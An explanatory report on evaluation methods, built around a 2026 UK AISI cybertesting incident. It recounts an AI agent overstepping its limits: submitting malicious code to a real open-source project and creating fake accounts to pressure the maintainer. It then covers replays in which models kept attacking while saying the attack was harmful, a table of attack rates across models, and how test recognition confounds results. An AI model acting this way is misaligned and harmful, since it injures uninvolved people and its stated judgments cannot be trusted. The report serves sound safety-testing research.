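In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was measuring how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, the purpose was to compare an existing cyber range, a simulated network for such tests, with a new one. AISI did 122 runs across seven models. In each run, the agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters.

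In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

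The test was designed to measure whether agents solved the challenge, but the failure was an attack outside that target. AISI noticed it because its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Results that recorded only whether each agent solved the challenge would not have revealed the attack.

This is a strong example for people who worry about failures that nobody has named. It is weaker evidence for exploratory tools such as Petri, because AISI wasn't using one to look for misconduct. The task was hard and open-ended, which gave the agents many chances to do something unexpected. Some of the instructions were also misconfigured, so the challenge looked impossible within its rules, but some agents broke the limits even when they had the information they needed.

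### Replaying the incident with one fact changed

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) explains that the institute wanted to know why the model had acted this way, because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised. During the original run, Mythos 5 had called the maintainer a "persona", as if they were part of the simulation, so investigators needed to find out whether it would have stopped given better evidence that the maintainer was real.

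Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident:

1. Take the transcript just before the model submitted the malicious code, and have the model summarise its work so far. Agents often continue long tasks from such summaries.
2. Remove misleading words such as "persona" from the summary.
3. Add up to 16 facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test.
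4. Let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another model simulating the internet.
5. Separately, ask the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

The investigators varied the number of added facts from none to 16 in nine steps, and ran each model 25 times at each step. With about four added facts, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would do harm and was against the rules. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 facts. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

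The replay resembles directed fuzzing, with the transcript as the seed and the added facts as mutations. It also works like a metamorphic test in reverse, because an agent should change its behaviour when it learns that the target is a real person. A test that looked only for unwanted changes would have passed Mythos 5 because it behaved consistently. Tramèr and colleagues found the same limitation with images whose true class had changed while the model's answer stayed the same.

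The gap between the model's answers and its actions matters when choosing a test. Asking a model whether an attack would be harmful takes one short exchange, while running it as an agent can take dozens of steps. For Mythos 5, asking alone would have given a reassuring result. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people, although the size of the gap depended on the wording of the question.

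Järviniemi and colleagues also looked for a common cause. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that the models gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. Mythos 5 gave such arguments more often than any other model. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence, although many human programmers have one. Every bad argument supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on.

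The investigators suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that helped them finish tasks. If so, the 15 arguments are symptoms of one fault, much like a cluster of similar misread digits. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

### From one transcript to 100 scenarios

A replay can't show how common a behaviour is, because every run starts from the same rare event. Järviniemi and colleagues generated 100 different simulated security challenges and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the rules. They ran the challenges through their own version of Petri, so a tool designed for exploration also works for a directed test if all the seeds concern one behaviour.

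| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
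| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column comes from the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before acting. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate, which alone would make them look equally safe. But GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, that a more capable version might get past.

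Järviniemi and colleagues also recorded how far each run progressed, from investigating an outside target to delivering the code. Like the margin for a classifier, these stages show how close a run came to the failure. Opus 4.8 delivered malicious code in only 8% of runs but created a fake identity in 27%. Most of its runs ended early because it reached the limit on how much text it could handle, so it might have delivered malicious code more often in longer tests.

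If 300 independent runs produce no attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The 300 runs of Opus 5.5 were three repeats of 100 scenarios, so they are not fully independent and the upper limit should be somewhat higher.

The models' ability to recognise tests makes the comparison even harder. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a check on whether a model acts as intended) in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's newer models did so much more often and attacked far less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so its 32% might overstate what it would do on a real network.

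The 60% for Mythos 5 comes from scenarios that were all security challenges beginning with a record of failed attempts, run with the developers' filters off, so it does not estimate the model's behaviour in ordinary use. The directed test does show that the original attack was not a one-off, since six of the eight models attempted delivery at least once.

### What would settle the best mix

In the AISI case, an open-ended run revealed the behaviour, a replay tested possible explanations, and a directed test measured how widely it occurred. That order makes sense, but one incident can't show how much of a testing budget should go to each kind of work. Gray Swan combines open-ended and directed testing differently. It runs public competitions in which people look for new attacks, then uses those attacks in its fixed tests.

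Researchers could compare testing strategies by planting unwanted behaviours in language models. One group would train, say, 20 copies of a model, each with one or two hidden behaviours. Some behaviours would be familiar, such as flattering the user, and others would be absent from existing tests or appear only late in a long task. Other teams, who didn't know what had been planted, would get equal computing and equal time to read transcripts. One team would run only directed tests, another would only explore, and the rest would use a quarter, half or three-quarters of their resources to explore before measuring what they found.

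The researchers would count the hidden habits each team identified and the false reports it made, and measure how accurately it estimated each habit's rate. Directed testing should do well on familiar habits. If the mixed teams found nearly as many of those and many more of the unfamiliar ones, exploration would be worth the effort. The teams would also need to run the models in settings that look like ordinary work, because a model that detected a test might not show its habits.

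Planted habits may be easier to find than natural ones, so a second comparison should use real incidents. Developers and institutes disclosed several in 2026, involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Researchers could take the versions of Petri and Bloom that existed before each incident, run them on the model involved, and see whether either would have given a warning. For Mythos 5, they could use Petri's January 2026 scenarios, which Anthropic released six months before the attack on the open-source project. They would have to fix the scenarios, judge and budget in advance, because anyone who knows about the attack can easily write a test that catches it.
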